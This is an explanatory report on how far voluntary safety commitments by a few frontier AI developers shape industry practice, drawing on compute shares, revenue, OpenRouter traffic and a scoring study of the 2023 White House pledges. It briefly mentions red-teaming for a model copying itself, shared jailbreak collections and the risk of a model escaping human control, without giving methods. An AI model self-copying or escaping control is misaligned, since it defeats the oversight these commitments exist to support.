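# How far voluntary safety commitments by a few leading AI developers shape the practice of the whole industry

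## What the commitments are, and how they could reach the rest of the industry

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made a series of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety practice that no law required at the time. These include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, letting outsiders probe it for weaknesses, and protecting its weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Far more companies build and sell AI than have made these commitments. If five or six of the leaders kept every promise they have made, how much of the industry's practice would change?

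The series began on July 21, 2023, when seven companies accepted the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That September, eight more companies signed, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish their own frameworks under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the number of signatories later reached 20. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). On September 29, 2026, executives of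 six companies signed a White House accord promising four layers of controls and audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Seoul text is the most demanding of the joint promises. It commits each signatory to stating in advance at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that point. Most frameworks express this through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. The signatories also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the limit they set.

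Both joint promises have a narrow scope, though. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the White House commitments of 2023 applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier of the day. The Seoul text applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer a year behind the leaders therefore has very few obligations under either, even if it has signed. The commitments can affect the rest of the industry only through spillover, meaning a change in other developers' practice caused by one developer's commitment.

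### How a promise can spread

The simplest way for commitments to spread is imitation. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its policy, wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards. It reported that this partly worked, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This claim needs testing because Anthropic is assessing its own influence. A rival can also copy a framework's format of thresholds and tiers but set the thresholds wherever it likes.

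Industry bodies can narrow that freedom by agreeing on shared standards. The main one, the Frontier Model Forum, is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the White House announcement. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted at the time that three of the seven signatories had not joined. Two of those, Amazon and Meta, joined in May 2024. The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices, advance safety science, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. Its most useful product may be agreement on definitions. In May 2025 it published a brief on an emerging consensus about a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In March 2025 its members also signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities,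 threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) among the things they have since exchanged.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must show that it has the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and it must already have a track record of safety. These criteria exclude small developers and careless ones, so the companies whose practice most needs to change are the least likely to get in. Employees of six member companies fill the board, and xAI, which signed at Seoul, has no seat. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025, and none of its three mandates includes punishing a member that falls short.

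Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to a report relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

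Pressure from customers, staff and investors is a third route. A bank or hospital that buys AI could demand the same tests from every supplier, including those that never signed a commitment. Employees can threaten to leave, and investors can treat a weak safety record as a liability. The signatories of the 2026 accord appealed to this kind of motive when they wrote that audits would give customers and the public confidence in the technology (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, likewise argues that reputation, contracts and pressure between firms sustain self-regulation without government backing. This mechanism is plausible, but the signatories' statement is weak evidence that customers changed anything.

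Published methods can also help developers that have no interest in joining anything. A good test for dangerous biological knowledge is expensive to build but cheap to run again. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's founding companies and several philanthropies paid for, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory troubleshooting. Its makers offer the test to safety teams, regulators and academics. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily people can discover and use the technique. The Forum is taking public comments on the scale until December 21, 2026. Tools like these make good practice easier for every developer, but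 they don't give developers a reason to adopt it.

The last route is law, since a voluntary practice gives lawmakers a worked example and evidence that companies can follow it. Anthropic says frameworks like its own helped inform rules in California, New York and the European Union that require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Law is the only route that reaches developers unwilling to act voluntarily. But voluntary commitments can also make legislation less likely, because a government that already has a promise from companies may feel less need to legislate. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien asked whether the White House commitments would lead to regulation or block it.

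### What works against spread

Free-riding means benefiting from others' safety efforts without contributing to them. AI developers share a reputation and, to some extent, a political fate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, with much of the harm falling on its competitors. Each company therefore has reason to take less care than would be best for the industry as a whole. The paper proposes that insurers police the developers they cover, so that developers would pay for carelessness before an accident happens.

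Displacement happens when risky uses or customers move from developers that impose restrictions to developers that do not. If one company's model refuses to help write malicious code and another's agrees, the user switches. The first company keeps its commitment but loses a customer, and the harm still occurs. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make switching especially easy, and the early commitments did not settle what to do about them. Under the 2023 text, companies would release weights "only when intended", but, as Ee and O'Brien observed, it gave no guidance on how a company should decide whether to release them.

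The third obstacle is competitive pressure, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models formally. In the model, three labs each divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Reaching very advanced AI earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Each lab therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

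Gan asks how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the required cut in cumulative hazard is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that binds all three labs, nobody gains or loses ground by waiting, and the hurdle drops to r alone, 0.25 percent. A racing lab thus turns down a great many delays that would suit the three of them jointly.

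If one lab in the model slows down by itself to the pace that the common rule would set, its two rivals slow down only partway, from using 50 percent of their computing power for capability research to using 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Imposing the same restraint on all three labs would lower it to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves about 27 percent of the possible reduction. But if the prize is worth less than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, a small slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up.

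These figures illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a published scenario and fits κ so that the labs race as fast as that scenario assumes. The model also concerns speed, which is probably the biggest sacrifice a frontier developer could make, whereas most of the commitments ask for testing and safeguards. Anthropic reports that it put its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place alone and at reasonable cost, but warns that the protections it once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. If both statements are right, less demanding practices should spread fairly easily, while more demanding ones should stall until something binds every developer.

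### Signing, publishing, following and reducing harm

People who argue about whether voluntary commitments "work" often mean different things by the word. They may mean that a company signed a promise, that it published a policy saying how it would keep the promise, that it did what the policy says, or that the world became safer as a result. Success at one of these stages is poor evidence of success at the next.

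Every Seoul signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty still had not published one late that year, including all three Chinese signatories.

Whether companies follow their policies is harder to see, because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. Outsiders can sometimes tell, as when a company has promised them access. Four developers agreed at the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to open their models to testing before release, and in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More often the company assesses itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the laboratories define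 what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and interpret the results. They can also rewrite the standard unilaterally, so a company that lowers a threshold and then meets it still complies with its policy.

Reduced harm is the level that matters, and the one with the least evidence. The International AI Safety Report notes that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects. Anthropic has found this link hard to establish in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. If a developer can't say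 how large a danger is, it can't say how much of it a safeguard removed. Harm prevented on one company's service may also move to another's.

### Did the promise cause the change?

When several companies start behaving alike, that is spillover only if one led and the others followed. They may instead all have responded to the same outside pressure, or each may have been going to make the change anyway.

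The events of autumn 2023 show how hard it is to separate a company's influence on its rivals from government pressure. Anthropic published its policy in September. That same month the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies, and six did so on October 27, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the name of Anthropic's policy, and the government said that several companies were already putting the idea into practice. So when OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced frameworks soon afterwards, they may have been copying a rival, responding to the government, or finishing work already under way. The idea may also have passed from companies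 to the government and then to other companies, in which case both leadership and outside pressure played a part.

It is similarly unclear whether developers agreed to government testing because their competitors had. OpenAI and Anthropic have had evaluation partnerships with a US government centre since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, which suggests that all five companies were responding to pressure from the same government.

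In such cases, timing alone can't show whether a practice spread through government pressure or imitation. It is more useful to look at developers that no government approached, which should be slow to adopt the practice if pressure explains it but should pick it up if imitation does. The details of a practice also help. A minister's request can explain why six companies published under the same nine headings, but it can't easily explain why two of them chose the same unusual threshold or built the same kind of filter, unless the minister asked for that too. Anthropic says that some companies have added bioweapon filters similar to its own, and a dated technical comparison could show whether they borrowed the design.

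To tell whether a company would have acted anyway, we need to know what it did before it signed and what it gave up to keep its promise. A developer that delayed a profitable release provides much better evidence that the promise had force than one that promised to hire outside testers when it already did so. Internal records from the time would be better still, because public accounts come from interested parties. The company that moved first tends to take credit for what the others did, while they tend to say they had already planned to do it.

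When a company abandons a commitment, its rivals' response also helps show how much that commitment influenced them. If rivals keep a safeguard after the company that introduced it has dropped it, they probably have their own reasons for keeping it. If they drop it soon afterwards, and no new law or change of government explains the timing, the first company's promise was probably why they had kept it.

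## How much of AI computing and use a few developers account for

The larger the share of the world's AI that the frontier developers run, the less it matters whether other companies copy their safety practices, because the developers' own compliance covers more of the industry. Their share is somewhere between a tenth and nearly all, and it depends on whether one counts the chips a company owns, the chips it uses, its customers, its revenue, or the amount of text its models process.

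### Who owns the chips

Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors, which differ so much in speed that a simple count would mean little. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that estimates who has how much computing power, converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Real performance depends on the task, so comparisons between fleets of different chips are rough.

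Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent.

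The Chinese figure is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling supplies the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the US hyperscalers. It gives no estimate of the capacity rented abroad.

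Four of the five hyperscalers signed the White House commitments in 2023, but those commitments concern the models a company builds itself. A chip that Amazon rents out may be running anyone's model, so the signatories may control a smaller share of the world's AI than of its chips.

### Who uses the chips

The reach of the commitments depends more on which developers use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five US developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). All five have signed at least one of the joint commitments. One of them, SpaceXAI, is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

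| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is also uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter in its reference case, which leaves 16 million in operation and gives the five developers roughly 38 percent. A delay of two quarters leaves 12 million in operation and raises the share to 51 percent. With no delay, the share is 31 percent.

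The figures for the five developers are also uncertain. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how those companies divide their chips between their AI labs and their other work. Out of 16 million, the five would have 27 percent if every developer's true figure were at the bottom of its range and 55 percent if every one were at the top, though all five estimates are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

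The five developers with the most capacity probably used less than half of the world's total. Their share of the chips that run general-purpose language models, the kind of AI that safety frameworks cover, is almost certainly higher than 38 percent, because much of the remaining capacity has nothing to do with chatbots or coding agents. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's chips were used to choose ads and posts in mid-2025, and chips elsewhere generate video or model proteins. Smaller language-model developers and companies that serve open-weight models use some of the rest, but Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

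Cloud companies also host copies of some developers' models. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models may use up to about a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's whole fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which adds that a developer may lack operational control over such capacity. A safeguard that relies on monitoring customers could then depend on the cloud company as well as on the developer that made the commitment.

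These figures are a year old, and the industry has grown much larger since. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to an eighth of all the AI computing capacity in operation at the start of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

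More recent estimates suggest that computing power is becoming more concentrated. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would each pass 5 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, up from about 2 gigawatts or less at the start. He estimates that the two companies are taking about 30 percent of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent of the capacity added in 2027. If the trend holds, they would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028. Epoch AI reaches a similar result with simple arithmetic. If two companies start with 20 percent of the world total and grow a third faster than that total, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

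Both are extrapolations, and Patel doubts that the market could support the last part of this one. To buy 70 or 80 percent of new capacity, the two companies would have to bid up its price from $10–15 million a megawatt to perhaps $25–50 million. They can outbid others only because their models earn so much per chip. Patel argues that when they hold back their best models on safety grounds, those earnings stall and their buying power shrinks. If so, a developer that gives up earnings to keep a safety commitment also loses some of the market share that made the commitment matter.

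### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and what the owners could demand

Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, mainly because the developers can't afford to buy them up front. Epoch AI notes in an analysis of AI financing that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn in profit. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. The largest cloud companies can buy chips up front with the large profits from their older businesses, and renting from them lets developers pay as their own revenue comes in.

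This could give the owners leverage over developers. A cloud contract could require outside testing before a large training run, or let the owner suspend a customer that abandoned its safety framework. Such a clause would bind companies that never signed a commitment, and the owner could enforce it by cutting off access to its machines. If five companies agreed on a common clause, it could cover most of the world's capacity.

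A single owner would find it much harder to impose safety terms, because a developer that disliked them could place its next contract with another owner. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google, then added CoreWeave. It later agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

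The shortage of computing power gives its owners some leverage. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, so an owner that turned a developer away would soon find another customer. But that customer would probably pay less, since by Patel's figures Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt that costs $10–15 million to rent. Owners also profit directly from their tenants' growth. Amazon shares in the revenue from the Anthropic models it hosts, and Anthropic is by far the biggest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips. Google and SpaceX are in an even more awkward position because they compete with the developers they rent to, so any safety condition they set could easily look like an attempt to slow down a competitor.

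Epoch AI's accounts of these deals cover capacity, prices and revenue sharing, and include no case of an owner setting safety terms. Owners may also be losing the chance to set such terms, since OpenAI is developing its own chips and Anthropic is buying chips from Google to install for itself.

Even a clause that all five hyperscalers adopted would work better for training than for use. Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster that only a few companies can supply, but running an open-weight model takes far less hardware. Patel describes how someone could buy a single rack of Nvidia chips, download the weights of Kimi (a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI), install free software to run it, and start selling access at a profit.

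### Customers and revenue

OpenAI serves around one billion people, by Epoch AI's count, which is the best argument that a few companies' safeguards reach most ordinary users. The argument is weaker in China, because American developers' safeguards don't cover the use of Chinese models. ByteDance's assistant Doubao had 172 million monthly users in December 2025 and processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day, according to Caixin Global (2025). (Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes.) By March 2026, all Chinese models together were processing about 140 trillion tokens a day, according to the head of China's National Data Administration, as cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

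The leading developers look strongest when measured by revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026. It cites outside estimates of $175 billion to almost $200 billion for the whole generative AI market, which would give the two companies between 53 and 60 percent of it. This slightly overstates their share, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its cut. Still, no other company that only develops models comes close. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

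American businesses spend most of their AI money with the same two suppliers. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's share of US corporate spending on AI had risen to 40 percent while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 percent, which leaves a third for everyone else. There are signs of a shift toward open-weight models, but it is small so far. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 6.1 percent of its AI-buying customers were paying for platforms that serve these models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026).

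### The OpenRouter figures

Data from OpenRouter give a very different picture. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of competing models through one connection. Journalists and investors often quote its figures because few other companies publish how many tokens each model processes.

US models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell between June 2025 and June 2026, but some reports probably overstate the drop in saying it went from about 70 percent to about 30 percent. Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli put the Chinese share at around 20 percent in June 2025 and 48 percent at the end of June 2026. Developers from other countries are small on the platform (France's Mistral has 0.6 percent), so a Chinese share of 48 percent would leave US models with closer to half than to 30 percent. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a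 French analysis of OpenRouter's public data, found that Chinese models took a lasting lead around March 19, 2026 and reached nearly two thirds of use in July, which would put the US share at about a third that month.

American companies, like other customers, have turned to Chinese models. These models handled roughly 60 percent of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter that July, according to Bloomberg data in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on the service by weekly use that month.

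The newest figures cover the week that ended on November 22, 2026, when OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Chinese models therefore processed at least 53 percent of the total. The American share could be from 9 to 47 percent, depending on who made the less-used models that processed the remaining 80 trillion. Use was highly concentrated, but not among the companies with the most revenue. Two versions of one DeepSeek model processed 38 percent of all the tokens, so a commitment from DeepSeek alone would cover more of OpenRouter's traffic than many American commitments combined.

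OpenRouter is a small part of the market. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study from the investment firm a16z, reports that OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's own service for software developers averaged 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter has since grown about thirtyfold, to 30 trillion a day, but Chinese models alone were processing nearly five times that amount worldwide in March. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund) estimates the company's annual revenue at $140 million as of July 2026. That is far less than the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn, even after accounting for OpenRouter keeping only a fee on what its customers spend.

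OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than businesses that sign a contract with OpenAI or use whatever their cloud supplier offers. The data leave out those direct contracts, as well as cloud platforms and consumer apps, and so understate American developers' share of use. They also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. OpenRouter's data don't show how large that private use is.

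Even within OpenRouter, ranking developers by tokens gives the opposite order from ranking them by spending. Anthropic had about 12 percent of the tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to an August commentary in Fortune (2026). Customers send routine work such as summaries and data extraction to cheap models and save the expensive ones for hard problems. This split is mildly reassuring about harms that require the most capable model, but it offers no reassurance about harms that a cheap model can enable.

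OpenRouter is better evidence of how easily customers switch developers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the software startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions. Lindy wanted to cut costs, not escape any safeguard, but customers who did want to escape safeguards could switch just as quickly.

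### What a high share is worth

Whether 38 percent of computing or 60 percent of revenue is a lot depends on the harm in question. Some harms add up across uses. Every scam message that an AI model writes does a bit more damage, and so does every piece of dangerous medical advice. For these, a safeguard that covers part of the market prevents part of the harm, and a simple formula gives the proportion:

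reduction = s × e × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of harmful use that takes place on signatories' models, e is the fraction of that use their safeguard stops, and d is the fraction of the stopped use that moves to an unguarded model and succeeds there.

Suppose, for illustration, that signatories' models handle 80 percent of attempted scams (s = 0.8) and their safeguard stops 90 percent of those (e = 0.9). Out of 1,000 attempts, 800 go through signatories and 720 are blocked. If none of the blocked scammers go elsewhere, scams fall by 72 percent. If half of the blocked scams succeed on another model, only 360 are prevented, a reduction of 36 percent.

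In the same example, with half of the blocked use displaced, improving the safeguard from 90 to 99 percent effective raises the reduction from 36 to about 40 percent. Leaving the safeguard at 90 percent and cutting displacement to a quarter raises the reduction to 54 percent. A signatory that already has a good safeguard may therefore do more for safety by helping its competitors adopt one than by improving its own.

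The market shares above are imperfect estimates of s, because people who intend harm don't choose models the way other customers do. A share of 0.8 might be about right for American corporate spending, once Google's share is added to the 67 percent that OpenAI and Anthropic hold. It would be far too high for fraudsters who already know which models refuse them. With s at 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the reduction drops to 13.5 percent. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, as it did when OpenRouter customers left for cheaper models.

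Displacement varies just as much. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no reason to go elsewhere when a safeguard improves the answer, so d is close to zero and nearly all of the benefit remains. A teenager who asks for a fake nude of a classmate may give up after one refusal or may search for another app. A professional criminal will almost certainly keep looking. The commitments of a few large developers should therefore do the most to reduce accidents and impulsive misuse, especially since these developers have so many ordinary users, and the least to reduce organised crime.

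The formula doesn't work for harms that need only one unguarded model. A group that wants help making a dangerous pathogen will look for one capable model that answers, rather than spread its questions across the industry in proportion to market share. If it finds one, refusals from all the others won't stop it. The risk then depends on the weakest safeguard on any sufficiently capable model. As an illustration, if ten developers have such a model and each has an independent 90 percent chance of guarding it well, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one doesn't. The same applies to a model that might escape human control, since a single developer's failure could be enough.

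In these cases, a high share only delays the point at which a developer without safeguards reaches the same dangerous capability as the leaders. When computing power is concentrated, followers have fewer chips and take longer to catch up, but not much longer. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by months.

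A head start of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. When a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's makers can use that time to fix many of the flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. Defences against an engineered disease, such as new vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings, take years to put in place, so a few months would help much less.

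## The 2023 White House commitments: which companies kept them

The 2023 White House commitments are a good test of how far voluntary promises reach because many of the signatories were far from the frontier of AI development. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on July 21, 2023. In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in the summer of 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

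The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts try to make new models misbehave (known as red-teaming), looking for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking or a model copying itself.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for doing so.
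3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people tell when AI has generated a picture or a recording, for example through watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each major new model, covering its abilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
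8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can easily check some of the commitments, such as whether a company pays for reports of flaws in its AI models. But the seventh commitment includes "protecting children", and the text doesn't indicate how much protection would be enough.

The list of commitments stayed the same in September, but its scope changed. The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's best. The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Cohere therefore couldn't skip testing its next model because OpenAI's GPT-4 was better. In return, the September signatories got softer wording. They had to look for biological or cyber dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the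 new preamble states that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in the industry.

The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a company took some legal risk if it falsely claimed to have kept a commitment, but none if it said nothing.

### How the companies scored

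The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. The third commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

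The researchers then looked for public evidence on each indicator for all 16 companies, up to December 31, 2024. They used only what the companies themselves had published, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. A company got a point if the researchers found a document showing that it had done what the indicator described, and no point otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people assigning points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time.

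On average, the companies earned 53 percent of the available points. One version of the paper puts the average at 52 percent, while the conference version gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results. The individual scores in the fuller version add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3 percent.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM scored 53 percent, and none of the remaining companies scored higher. Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, came last with four points, or 13 percent. It earned them for belonging to a government-run consortium, describing what its models can do, doing safety research and working on privacy.

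The companies did worst at showing how they protect model weights. Both abstracts report an average of 17 percent for this commitment, with eleven companies at zero, but the results sections conflict, and Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference. The table of individual scores lists Palantir with all three points for weight security, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies at zero. Without those points, the figures match the abstracts. In either case, most signatories published nothing to show that they were protecting their weights.

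Watermarking has the highest average score, 92 percent, but many companies got those points because they made no audio or image models, which the researchers counted as meeting the commitment. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average for all 16 companies falls from 53 to 47 percent.

### Why the leading developers did best

The leading developers scored higher than the other companies, and this is the result that matters most for the rest of the industry. The July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45 percent. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent.

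These are nearly the same finding, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the Forum, and its score of 37 percent is below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early made little difference by itself.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Individual scores are uncertain (the text of one version gives Microsoft 83 percent and the other gives it 73), but chance errors are much less likely to produce a 34-point difference between two groups. The gap also remains when two indicators linked to Forum membership are excluded, with members leading by 73 percent to 42. Membership was the main basis for the point on belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and every member also got the point for sharing information with other companies.

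The table shows where the gap comes from. The group averages are calculated from the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | Six Forum members | Ten other signatories | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 83% | 35% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 10% | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 75% | 10% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 88% | 92% |
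| Public reports | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 43% | 55% |
| Help with society's problems | 50% | 27% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 74% | 41% | 53% |

One possible explanation is that the rubric suits companies that build frontier models. Two of the widest gaps are in red-teaming and flaw reporting, and a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has less to test and fewer weights to guard. The paper criticizes the White House for asking much the same of companies with very different businesses. Even Meta, a frontier developer, scored zero on weight security, perhaps partly because it released the weights of its main models and so had less to protect.

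This can't be the whole explanation, though. If we leave out red-teaming, weight security and flaw reporting, Forum members still lead by 80 percent to 51. They also did better on researching societal risks and on helping with society's problems. Both include work that any large technology company can do, such as protecting children and paying for education programmes. Inflection and Stability AI built their own models but scored 37 percent each, below Palantir, whose main business was data analysis (47 percent), and Scale AI, which mainly prepared training data (40 percent).

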